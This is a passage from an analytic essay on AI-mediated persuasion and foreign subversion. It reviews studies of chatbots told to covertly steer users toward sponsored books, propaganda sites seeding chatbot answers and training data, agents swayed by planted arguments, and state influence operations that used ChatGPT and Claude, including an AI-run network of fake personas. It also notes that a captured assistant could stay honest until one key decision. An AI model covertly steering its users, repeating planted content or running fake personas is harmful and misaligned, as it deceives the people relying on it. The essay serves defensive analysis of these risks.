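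These tests measured what Grok said, not whether anyone believed it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far an assistant's owner can steer people's choices. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a Kindle book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

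| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without users noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

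(Participants who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.)

Telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect on sales of sponsored books, while putting those books first had little. The warning and labels reduced these sales by an amount that could be due to chance. Secrecy reduced them more, halving the effect of persuasion as measured from the 20% baseline, but only 15% of participants in that group noticed any bias.

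The harm in this case was small. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. A fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so the chatbot could usually find a sponsored book that suited the reader. Steering everyone to a single bad book would be harder. Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1, and revealing the sponsorship reduced that willingness by only about five percentage points.

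Even so, the effect is far larger than that of eight weeks of stealth argument about basic income, which barely moved opinion. This is probably because the book buyers had asked for a recommendation and chose within minutes of getting it. They probably had no strong views about the books either. An owner's influence should therefore be greatest when people ask an assistant what to choose and have no firm preference.

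### Planting material in what assistants read

Outsiders can't change an assistant's instructions, but they can publish web pages for it to find. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that a Moscow-based network of sites called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024, mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Their employer, NewsGuard, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims, and the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. They identified the material as disinformation in another 48%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, and the rest were inconclusive.

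Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from locations in Britain and Switzerland, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the links to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure questions, not publishing them all, and counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

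Their own explanation is the "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching for it finds mostly the propaganda. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. This supports the explanation, but only three of the 13 questions were about widely known claims. If the links had been spread evenly, those three would have produced about eight of the 34 answers, and they produced none.

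Riddle Russia argues that the two findings are compatible, because propaganda works best where there is little else to read. An attacker can also create such a void by inventing an event, since nobody else will have written about it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial, but think ordinary users are unlikely to ask questions specific enough to reach one. That is reassuring about mass persuasion, but someone who has just heard an invented story may ask about it, and needs a good answer more than most.

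Chatbots have since done fairly well on newer stories, debunking about three quarters of false claims from China, Iran and Russia in the July 2026 test that Huo describes. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded. Defenders can respond by publishing too. Huo cites research suggesting that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data.

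Governments that control their own media may have more influence on chatbots than the Pravda network does. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public collection of training text matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. The researchers then trained an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on a further 6,400 state media documents. When prompted in Chinese, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

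Commercial models show the same pattern. Human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority reports that an updated test with GPT-5.5 still found this. The cross-country result is a correlation, and English is not a neutral standard, since English-language writers have their own views of foreign governments. Still, the training experiment shows that a modest amount of state media in the training data can change a model's answers, and people who use a chatbot in only one language don't see how its answers differ in another.

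### Persuading the assistant

An AI agent that reads web pages and email for its user will also read arguments meant to influence it. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an argument changes how an agent does a later, unrelated task. The agent first gave its view on a controversial issue. It then read another model's argument for the opposite view and had to commit to that view by restating it in its own words. Finally, it wrote a program or researched a topic such as how to quit smoking. Other agents read neutral text for comparison.

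Agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites after reading the argument than in the baseline condition. In the coding tasks, they worked faster and made larger revisions. How easily an agent changed its view did not reliably predict how much its work changed.

This is the weakest evidence that outsiders can turn an assistant against its user. Jeong and colleagues were concerned that a persuaded agent might consult fewer sources without the user noticing, but the persuaded agents consulted more. The experiment used small, older models, mainly GPT-4.1 nano, and only five tasks of each kind. Some models' opinions also seem to have been unstable. Llama 3.1 8B adopted and kept the opposite view in 87% of baseline trials, more often than with any persuasive tactic. Still, the study shows that checking an agent's final report may not reveal a change in how it did the work.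 Nobody has yet shown that persuading an agent about one subject makes it mislead its user about another.

### Asking for protection from disagreement

An assistant can also do harm by obeying its user. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, expects many people to let assistants filter the information they see. This filtering could be crucial for resisting outside persuaders. In one experiment, a warden cut a manipulative adviser's success by more than half. But some people may tell their assistant to keep anyone from persuading them of views they find reprehensible, even if some of those views are correct. Communities may also pressure their members to use such filters.

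A user might tell their assistant to hide attacks on their church. If a newspaper published good evidence years later that the church's leaders had stolen money, the assistant would hide the article, and the user would never see the evidence that would have made them change the setting. Finnveden calls this risk "lock-in", because people's judgment could become too poor for them to recognise a better source of information.

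People have always chosen newspapers they agree with, but they still come across other views at work or in the street. An assistant that screens everything on a person's devices could filter out unwelcome arguments however they were phrased. Even so, it seems unlikely to lock people into their views completely while they still talk to each other without an AI in between. There is no experimental evidence on how many people would ask for such a filter.

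A safer filter would flag deception and let disagreement through, although the two are hard to tell apart. Finnveden also suggests training AI to pass "ideological Turing tests", which means stating a view so well that its supporters can't tell the AI from one of their own. A user could then ask for the best case against their opinion without facing an opponent. But the people who most need to hear that case may never ask for it, and forcing their assistants to present it would mean someone else had taken control of those assistants.

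### Would people notice?

A compromised assistant is less dangerous if people stop trusting it when it misleads them. Jones and colleagues found that people tend to do so only if someone tells them the correct answers. This held even in one experiment where participants started with a correct answer, with confidence averaging 95%, and the AI argued for the wrong one.

When participants received feedback, an AI that had been right in four earlier conversations talked 67% of them out of their answer, while one that had been wrong in all four succeeded with 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. Participants who realised that the AI was often wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

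People trusted assistants highly from the start. In another experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements with participants, compared with 50% for human advisers. Its later influence depended on its record. It succeeded in 90% of final conversations after being right four times, but in only 55% after being right twice. A good record made no detectable difference for human advisers. Someone who wanted to use a captured assistant to influence one important decision would therefore do best to leave it honest until then.

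In politics, people rarely get the feedback that would expose a bad adviser. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the 2026 midterms may have been the first American elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. In one of its examples, Claude recommended voting for Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass over city council member Nithya Raman. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

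Such errors seem to be common. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI's headline figure is a 90% failure rate, but this combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is a weaker measure of how many voters the answers would mislead. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* audited nearly 1,000 answers and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

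Neither study shows that anyone planted these errors or that the errors changed votes. People rarely ask Claude how to vote, though asking once could be enough to mislead a voter. The larger risk may be that people use the same assistants to check what campaigns tell them. The newsletter anchorchange, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, describes a poll in which 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check claims.

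### Running your own assistant or asking several

If each person ran a loyal AI on their own device, as Buterin proposes, a company couldn't change the assistant's instructions overnight. Open-weight models make this possible, but publishing a model's weights doesn't make it loyal to its user. Two of the five models in the book experiment, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B, have published weights, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five in how well they steered buyers. Users are protected when they control the instructions themselves, which they don't in a free app that a stranger has built on an open-weight model.

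A model run at home also keeps any bias from its training and searches the same web as other models. Developers can remove some of the bias. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers excluded Pravda sites from its training data and filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. Users have to trust the makers' judgment of what counts as propaganda, but outsiders can criticise the filtering rules if the makers publish them.

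Asking several assistants helps most against an owner who is steering one of them, because the other assistants' owners have no reason to go along. In general, it helps less when the assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose three assistants each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on 2.8% of questions. If they all rely on the same bad source, they will all be wrong on the same 10%, and their agreement will make the error more convincing.

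Most people will not ask three assistants about every question. In Huo's report, the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield recommends the easier habit of asking the same chatbot to look at the evidence again, which usually produces a better answer. This may correct a careless answer, but it won't help if the chatbot's owner has told it which side to take.

### Outside audits

The test Huo describes shows what auditors can do without a company's cooperation. Researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put these to six chatbots and compared the answers with fact-checks. After they shared the failures, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for those queries, and Google said some of its responses had changed. It is unclear whether either company's product improved on questions the auditors had not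 asked.

If auditors keep their questions secret, as NewsGuard partly did, nobody can check their work, but if they publish them, companies can fix those answers and leave the rest alone. The gap between NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues shows how much the choice of questions and scoring matters. Auditors could publish old questions and keep writing new ones.

Audits can easily miss rare or targeted steering. Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers. If an owner steers one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of that size has only a 34% chance of including a steered one, which the auditors would then have to recognise. If the owner steers only certain users, or only in the last days of a campaign, a test with new accounts a month earlier would find nothing.

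Access to an assistant's instructions and records would help outsiders detect whether it was compromised. The New York Times could trace Grok's changes because it had the instructions xAI used at different times. Alyukov and colleagues want more access for auditors and aggregated data on how people really use chatbots. Finnveden suggests that developers also describe how they trained their models and protect employees who report wrongdoing. Opposition parties or allied governments with enough expertise could repeat key experiments. Most people can't, and would have to rely on an auditor's reputation.

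### When everyone relies on the same model

When people rely on many different advisers, one adviser's mistake affects only a few people, but if half a country uses the same AI model, a single flaw exposes half the country. A method that deceives one copy of the model will probably deceive the others. More people could be sharing a model than it appears, because companies with different names often build their products on the same one.

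Using several models makes a mass failure less likely, but does not necessarily reduce the average number of people affected. Suppose each assistant has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If everyone uses the same one, there is a 1% chance that the whole country is exposed. If ten assistants each serve a tenth of the country and fail independently, the average share exposed is still 1%, but the chance of exposing more than half the country is below one in a billion. This matters for elections because when everyone is pushed in the same direction, there are no opposing errors to partly cancel the effect.

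It is doubtful that models from different companies fail independently. No study seems to have measured the risk of shared failure directly, but Waight and colleagues found the influence of state media in models from several companies. The problem may be growing, since Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than those in the original study. Using models from different companies therefore protects better against steering than against bad training data that the models share.

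Concentration also has advantages, because more people examine a popular model and one fix protects all its users. Ten smaller companies might each have weaker security, which would raise the 1% in the example. A few well-audited assistants with different owners and training data would probably be safer than one assistant or hundreds.

In the experiment with human participants, the warden and the adversary were both Gemini models. The experiment therefore shows that a warden can catch a model from its own developer when someone else has told that model to deceive. It does not show what would happen if the developer were behind the deception, and a user worried about that would need a warden from another company.

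## Could a state subvert a rival instead of fighting it?

A foreign government could exploit all of these weaknesses together by targeting a rival's public feeds, private chats and everyday AI assistants. If it did this well enough, it might get what it wanted without a war. States have tried to weaken each other from within since antiquity, and their results give some idea of how much difference AI would have to make for this to succeed.

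### What states have gained from subversion

*A Measure Short of War* (2025), by the historian Jill Kastner and the political scientist William Wohlforth, traces subversion from ancient Greece to the 2016 American election. The methods have changed little. Athens and Sparta paid bribes, backed factions in rival cities and secretly hired orators to sway the public, according to Massari's profile of Kastner, also called *A Measure Short of War* (2026). Subversion is much cheaper than war, and a government can scale it back if the victim starts to react.

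How far a state goes depends largely on whom it faces. Great powers at peace with each other mostly stick to propaganda and disinformation, because anything more could start a war that neither wants. They go much further against weaker countries. Wohlforth (2020), in *Realism and great power subversion*, explains this as a weighing of costs and benefits, and finds that the conditions for highly consequential subversion between great powers are "quite limited and reversible". According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, the main thesis of *A Measure Short of War* is similarly that equals use subversion less than they could because they fear escalation and damage to their reputations. The modest record of subversion between great powers therefore partly reflects restraint, and does not show what an all-out attempt would achieve.

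One apparent success is Otto von Bismarck's campaign in France. In the 1870s, the German chancellor thought a restored French monarchy would endanger the newly unified Germany, so he used newspapers and bribes to nudge the French public towards keeping their republic. They did keep it, though many had their own reasons for doing so. Kastner compares subversion to fertiliser, because a farmer can't always tell how much the fertiliser helped.

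Other attempts failed or backfired. Philip II of Spain encouraged Catholic uprisings in England and plots against Elizabeth I, who supported Dutch rebels against Philip in return. Neither got what they wanted this way, and in 1588 Philip sent the Armada. In 1953 American and British agents overthrew Iran's elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. Their governments gained about 25 years of strategic advantage, then faced more than 45 years of hostility after the revolution of 1979.

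Levin's *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* counts 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's election between 1946 and 2000. That is about one in nine of the competitive national elections for executive office in those years. On average, the side they helped gained about three percentage points, and open interventions worked better than secret ones. In Yugoslavia in 2000, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost power. The opposition candidate, Vojislav Koštunica, won outright in the first round with 51.7% of the vote. Levin estimates that without American help the two would have been nearly tied in that round, with neither reaching half of the vote.

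This is strong evidence that outsiders can change who governs a country, but it may not carry over to AI persuasion. A promise to lift sanctions works because the state making it can keep it, and a better chatbot would not make the promise more believable. Great powers also chose where to intervene, and Levin calls interventions an "inside job" in *Meddling in the Ballot Box* because they usually happen only where an important domestic group wants the help. Interventions can also backfire. In founding elections, a country's first competitive ones, foreign help lowered the favoured side's result by 6.7 points on average, according to Levin's chapter *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*.

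### Why fast, powerful and controlled subversion is rare

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why subversion usually achieves less than its planners hope. Subversion exploits weaknesses in a system of rules, such as a ministry, a political party or a computer network. The attacker has to find a weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control over part of the system and keep it until the operation has its effect. The effort this takes limits how quickly the operation can work, how large its effects can be and how much control the attacker has over them.

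- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation to its first effects. Spies may need to learn a language or a profession, and hackers can spend months studying a network.
- **Intensity** combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- **Control** covers both the attacker's hold on the system it has infiltrated and its influence over what happens as a result.

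Improving one of these three tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry does less reconnaissance, makes more mistakes and is more likely to lose control. One that attacks more targets gives more people a chance to discover the operation. One that wants precise effects needs more time and must limit the operation's scale. Maschmeyer argues in *Subversion* that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three, so most operations turn out "too slow, too weak, or too volatile".

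The case of the East German spy Günter Guillaume shows that subversion can be slow and can have a powerful effect that its planners did not want. Guillaume moved to West Germany in 1956 but did not become a close aide to its chancellor, Willy Brandt, until the 1970s. Brandt, whose policy of better relations had benefited East Germany, resigned after West Germany exposed Guillaume in 1974.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major Russian cyber operations against Ukraine. They attempted election interference, sabotage and economic disruption. Russia was much stronger and had years to practise, which should have favoured it, but the trilemma still limited what it achieved. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's low estimate of such operations ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argues that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important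 and more urgent. If so, subversion is least suited to gaining control over a rival's policy, which is the largest goal.

### Which limits does AI relax?

AI helps most by increasing the number of people a state can target. One operator can now hold conversations with thousands of people in their own languages, which once took a large staff. AI does less to increase the effect on each person when the persuader has to stay hidden. For example, eight weeks of covert argument about basic income barely changed opinion.

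Contacting more people also makes discovery more likely, however little the messages cost. Suppose each person contacted has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation. Contacting 1,000 people then carries about a 10% risk of exposure, and contacting 100,000 makes exposure practically certain. A better model might lower the risk per person, but the operator would have to cut it a hundredfold to contact 100,000 people as safely as 1,000.

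AI speeds up only some of the work of subversion. A model can write fluently in a foreign language at once, and needs only an afternoon to read everything an official has published. But nobody can shorten the months it takes for a stranger to become a familiar voice. A government that expects a crisis in two years can start building relationships now, but one that faces a surprise next week has to use the accounts and contacts it already has.

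Control over the consequences improves least. Unlike a human spy, an AI agent will not defect, but it may refuse an instruction or leave records with the company that hosts it. Open-weight models avoid leaving those records. Operators could also rehearse a campaign in simulation. Olejnik and colleagues built a simulator for defensive research that runs an influence campaign among up to 100,000 AI agents and compares the result with a matching run without the campaign. But the researchers set the rules for how the agents change their views, so the results don't estimate how far a real public would move.

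The trilemma describes trade-offs between speed, scale and control with everything else held equal, so it does not rule out a technology that improves all three. A state with capable AI could act faster than before at the same scale and with the same control. It would still face the trade-offs, and the defender may have improved as well.

A state can also persuade openly, through a broadcaster or a popular assistant that everyone knows is foreign. It then doesn't risk being exposed, but its audience has a reason to be sceptical. In one British experiment, telling people what instructions a campaign chatbot had been given halved its effect, and knowing that a rival government runs an assistant might weaken its influence similarly.

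### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

The best-measured attempt by one great power to sway another's voters is the Twitter campaign run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) repeatedly surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds.

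An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the operation's posts, but few appeared in most people's feeds. In the final month, the average feed contained about four a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. A tenth of users accounted for 98% of the exposure, and the typical user's feed contained none of the operation's posts. The feeds of self-described strong Republicans contained about nine times as many as those of Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who probably supported Donald Trump already.

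Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For voting, they estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a rise of 0.78 points among users would be less than 0.2 points across all adults.

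These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned the posts at random. They also leave out Facebook and the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and released, which may have mattered more. And they describe accounts run by people, who could not hold long conversations with millions of voters. The results still show that a foreign campaign's potential reach can badly overstate its influence.

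Kastner thinks Russia largely failed if it wanted to weaken the United States or change American foreign policy. Exposure led to better security, and Congress has provided more than $1 billion in election security grants since 2018. But American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia also wanted to undermine faith in the democratic process, and worry about the integrity of elections remains widespread on both left and right. Much of that worry has domestic causes, so it is hard to say how much of it Russia caused.

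### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court went further than any American institution did when it annulled a presidential election in December 2024, after an outsider, Călin Georgescu, had won the first round (The Rio Times, *Why Romania's Court Cancelled a Presidential Election*, 2026). Georgescu had campaigned heavily on TikTok. Intelligence files that the government released two days before the ruling described a coordinated campaign there and suggested Russian involvement.

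Later information made the story less clear. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that month that the tax authority had found that money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, funded one TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan said the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He then clarified that this was a legal point about the ruling and did not mean that Russia had not tried to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026).

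According to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026), the report Dan had promised on the affair had not appeared by the second anniversary of the ruling. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) says each camp has settled on its own explanation because nobody has offered a convincing one based on clear evidence. Simina Tănăsescu, the president of the Constitutional Court, says the ruling alerted the world to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). Even if it did, that is not evidence that AI won votes for Georgescu.

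The Romanian case is therefore weak evidence that foreign persuasion can win an election, and better evidence that a state may be unable to establish what happened to it, even after two years. It also shows how damaging a response can be. European Union officials defended the annulment, while the Kremlin and the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised it. If Russia mainly wanted Romanians to lose confidence in their elections, the annulment may have helped it as much as anything on TikTok did.

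### State operations that use AI

AI developers have since caught several operations with apparent links to governments. In June 2025 OpenAI described one, probably based in China, whose staff used ChatGPT to write social media comments and their own performance reviews. In February 2026 it reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but this apparently made little difference because other capable models were available. The user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

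In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for clients in several countries. Claude wrote some of the material and decided when each account should comment, share or like a post. None of the posts went viral. Most operations in these reports reached few real people, although the reports cover only those that the developers caught.

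The most ambitious plans to become public come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents about its system for profiling people and generating tailored propaganda. They said the company had worked on influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other public figures. GoLaxy denied doing such work. The documents are good evidence of interest in targeting elites, but not that the system changed anyone's mind. As internal company documents, they may also exaggerate what the system can do.

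### The case for dominance without war

Winning one election, or delaying one decision, is much less than dominance. A dominant state could reliably get its rival to adopt policies that the rival would otherwise reject, without fighting. An argument that AI persuasion could achieve this needs five premises:

1. The attacker can reach enough of the population, or the right few people.
2. Their opinions or loyalties shift.
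3. The shift changes policy, alliances or who governs.
4. The change lasts.
5. The victim neither notices in time nor retaliates effectively.

**Reaching people.** Foreign governments can already put messages in front of millions of people, and AI makes those messages nearly free to produce. But a post in someone's feed may go unread, and domestic politicians and journalists produce far more posts than any foreign campaign has managed. A state that controls a popular AI assistant is in a much better position because people choose to talk to the assistant. Unless the state were willing to be conspicuous, though, it could raise its own concerns only when they fit the conversation.

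**Shifting opinion or loyalty.** In the laboratory, a single conversation with a chatbot can move opinion by 10 points or more on subjects such as taxes or college fees. Loyalty to one's country in a dispute with a rival is probably much firmer, and researchers have not tried to change it in an experiment. But an attacker may not need to change loyalty. It could instead persuade voters that defending an ally costs too much, or that both sides in a conflict are equally to blame, which are more ordinary opinions. Persuasion on these subjects could work quite well if people gave it their attention.

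**Changing what the government does.** Levin's results support this premise most directly, because three points are enough to decide many elections. A referendum on leaving an alliance could be as close. But governments also answer to parliaments, courts, armed forces and businesses, which may all resist a sudden change of policy. And if interventions usually depend on help from inside the country, the attacker has to work with local politicians who have their own aims. A candidate who wins with foreign help can turn against the helper once in office, since revealing the help would hurt them both.

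Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. But a temporary change of opinion can matter for years if it decides an election, because the winner stays in office after voters have changed their minds. A friendly government could then take over broadcasters or weaken the courts, so that it no longer depended on persuasion. The result of the 1953 coup in Iran lasted about 25 years because the coup restored a ruler whom voters could not remove. It ended badly for the coup's foreign sponsors, when the 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power.

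People often fail to notice persuasion, and Romania's experience suggests that governments can struggle to prove who was behind it. But to dominate a rival this way, a state would need a long series of favourable decisions on matters the rival cares about. Repeated concessions to the same foreign power would begin to look suspicious even if nobody could trace a single message. The rival's opposition parties would have good reason to point this out, and its armed forces would still be able to retaliate.

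Each premise is plausible for some countries at some moments, but the argument works only if all five hold. If the attacker had a 70% chance of success at each step after succeeding at the previous ones, it would succeed overall 17% of the time. These numbers are invented, and an attacker that fails secretly and loses little can try again. But repeated attempts give the victim more chances to notice, and each discovery makes the next attempt harder.

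The case for subversion instead of war is strongest when the target is a small, divided country that faces a close vote and has a large party already friendly to the attacker, and weakest when the target is another great power. For both, it seems much more likely that subversion would only make the target slower to respond in a crisis, or less willing to help an ally, for a few months. That could decide the outcome if the attacker had an army ready to use the delay, but the subversion would then be preparation for a war rather than a substitute for one.

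### Open and closed countries

Two states with equally good models may not be equally exposed to foreign persuasion. A democracy usually lets its citizens read foreign media, join foreign social networks and use foreign chatbots. China blocks many of these and requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities before offering them. Its government can therefore try to persuade people abroad through channels that it denies to others at home.

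Control over assistants could make this gap much wider. A government that decides which assistants its citizens may use can also influence how those assistants answer questions about its rivals. Even without this influence, models trained on state media tend to favour the government. Citizens of open countries, meanwhile, can rely on an assistant run by a company in a rival country, and that company could change the assistant's instructions during a crisis.

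Open media can also carry a foreign story into the national news. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) describe what happened after a man killed six people at a Sydney shopping centre in April 2024. Accounts that spread antisemitic and pro-Kremlin material falsely named a Jewish student as the killer. A national broadcaster repeated the name, and the student faced abuse for about 14 hours. People corrected the story, and some who had spread it apologised. But the falsehood could spread without sophisticated AI because the police did not name anyone for the first few hours.

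Van Diggelen and colleagues point out one important advantage for the defending country. Its government can require a social network to change its design, or ban it, while an attacker can only post, share and react like any other user. But citizens feel the harm from defensive measures directly when a platform deletes their posts or closes their accounts, whereas an attacker tries to avoid annoying the people who spread its message. A heavy-handed defence can therefore lose public support faster than the attack does.

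Wohlforth warns in Massari's profile that democracies that exaggerate the threat will end up "subverting" themselves by repressing supposed foreign agents and restricting free speech. This is a serious objection to copying the closed countries' approach. Copying it would also give whoever governs the tools to persuade their own population without competition, which a subversive neighbour might welcome.

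Closed countries also have weaknesses. If most people use one or two approved assistants, an attacker who compromises those can reach nearly everyone. People who distrust official news may give more weight to whatever gets in from outside. And where a handful of people make the important decisions, an attacker has fewer minds to change. Kastner thinks that democracies are more robust than people give them credit for, and one good reason to agree is that an attacker would have to win over many separate people and institutions. On balance, closed countries seem better protected against mass persuasion from abroad, but possibly worse protected against the persuasion of a few leaders.

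### Persuading a few people who matter

An attacker who wants a particular decision may do better to target the decision-makers than the public. Suppose a parliament of 300 members would approve an arms shipment by 155 votes to 145. Changing six members' minds would defeat it by 151 to 149. A campaign to shift voters would have to persuade many thousands of people, and would still depend on their representatives noticing.

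An attacker can also spend far more on each person. At $1 million each, an operation against the 117 members of Congress in GoLaxy's files would cost $117 million, less than American campaigns and their allies spent promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. That would pay for years of attention to each member: fake constituents who write thoughtful letters, an invented research institute that publishes helpful briefings, and friendly contacts who appear to share the member's interests. States have always worked on officials in this way, but with human agents they could afford to target only a few.

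AI makes such operations cheaper, but it is much less clear whether it makes them more effective. The experiments on AI persuasion tested members of the public, mostly on subjects they had thought little about. A minister or general knows more about the question at hand, has usually taken a public position on it, and hears from colleagues whose job is to disagree. In the largest test of tailored messages, using personal data made them only a little more persuasive. Knowing about an official's private debts or affairs would help an attacker more, but mainly with bribery and blackmail rather than persuasion.

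Officers could be the hardest group to persuade and the most dangerous if persuaded. In a crisis, an attacker might only need to convince a few loyal officers that a warning was a false alarm, or that the other side was about to back down. If an officer acted on that belief within an hour, there would be no time for the effect to fade or for a fact-checker to respond. Procedures already guard against this by requiring several people to confirm important orders. That protection would be weaker if they all consulted the same AI, because their judgments would no longer be independent.

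Defending a few hundred officials is also much easier than defending a population, as Buterin's fallback plan assumes. A government can give them wardens, check the identity of people who contact them, and train staff to be suspicious of convenient new friends. A warden's false alarms matter less here, because a defence minister is more likely to be manipulated than an ordinary citizen, and the manipulation would do more harm. The hard part is deciding whom to protect, since an attacker can instead target an official's advisers, relatives, donors or favourite columnist.

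### Would the threat of retaliation deter?

If two states can each subvert the other, both might hold back. Kastner and Wohlforth's account of great powers suggests that fear of escalation has often had this effect. The prospect of other forms of retaliation can also deter an attacker, since the victim could impose sanctions, expel diplomats or send weapons to the attacker's enemies.

The threat of counter-subversion in particular looks unreliable. The victim must first be confident about who attacked it, and Romania's case shows how long that can take. AI may make attribution slower still by letting a small state, a private company or a political party run an operation that looks like Russia's or China's. If the government waits for proof, it may respond years after the vote it wanted to protect, but retaliating sooner could start a second conflict with a country that wasn't responsible.

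Open countries are also at a disadvantage in carrying out the threat. They have difficulty getting messages past a closed country's controls, and their own voters may object when they discover what their government has been doing. Yet the rulers of closed countries often seem to fear foreign influence more than its measured effects justify. Between 2003 and 2005, popular movements overthrew governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Western organisations had openly supported civil society and media training in the region. Kastner says Moscow saw this as a brilliant campaign of subversion moving towards Russia.

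Fear of this kind might make a government cautious, but it might also lead the government to attack first, or convince it that its own operations are only a response to ones already under way. Kastner lists an implacable rival and an existential dispute over Ukraine among the circumstances that led Russia to act in 2016. Elizabeth I's support for the Dutch rebels did not persuade Philip II of Spain to leave England alone, and the two countries went to war.

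Cheap AI would let weaker countries retaliate too. At present a great power can subvert a small neighbour with little risk of a comparable reply. If the neighbour could run its own campaign against the great power's voters or officials, it could do some harm in return. But any country able to retaliate could also strike without provocation, so cheap AI might make subversion more common instead of deterring it. A small country would probably gain more from allies who promised in advance to investigate attacks together and respond with sanctions, because the attacker could not block sanctions by controlling its own media.

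## Who gains as everyone's models improve?

If rival states or rival campaigns all get better models at the same rate, the improvements may not cancel out. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explained why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), which examines what happens when attacker and defender increase their investments by the same proportion.

Some earlier definitions of the offense-defense balance ruled this question out by implying that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million must just overcome $2 million. But a country that can only afford a wall along half its border gets little protection, because the attacker will go around it. Twice the money buys a complete wall, which is much more than twice as useful. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but did not extend the line along the Belgian border,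 apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

### Attack first, then defence

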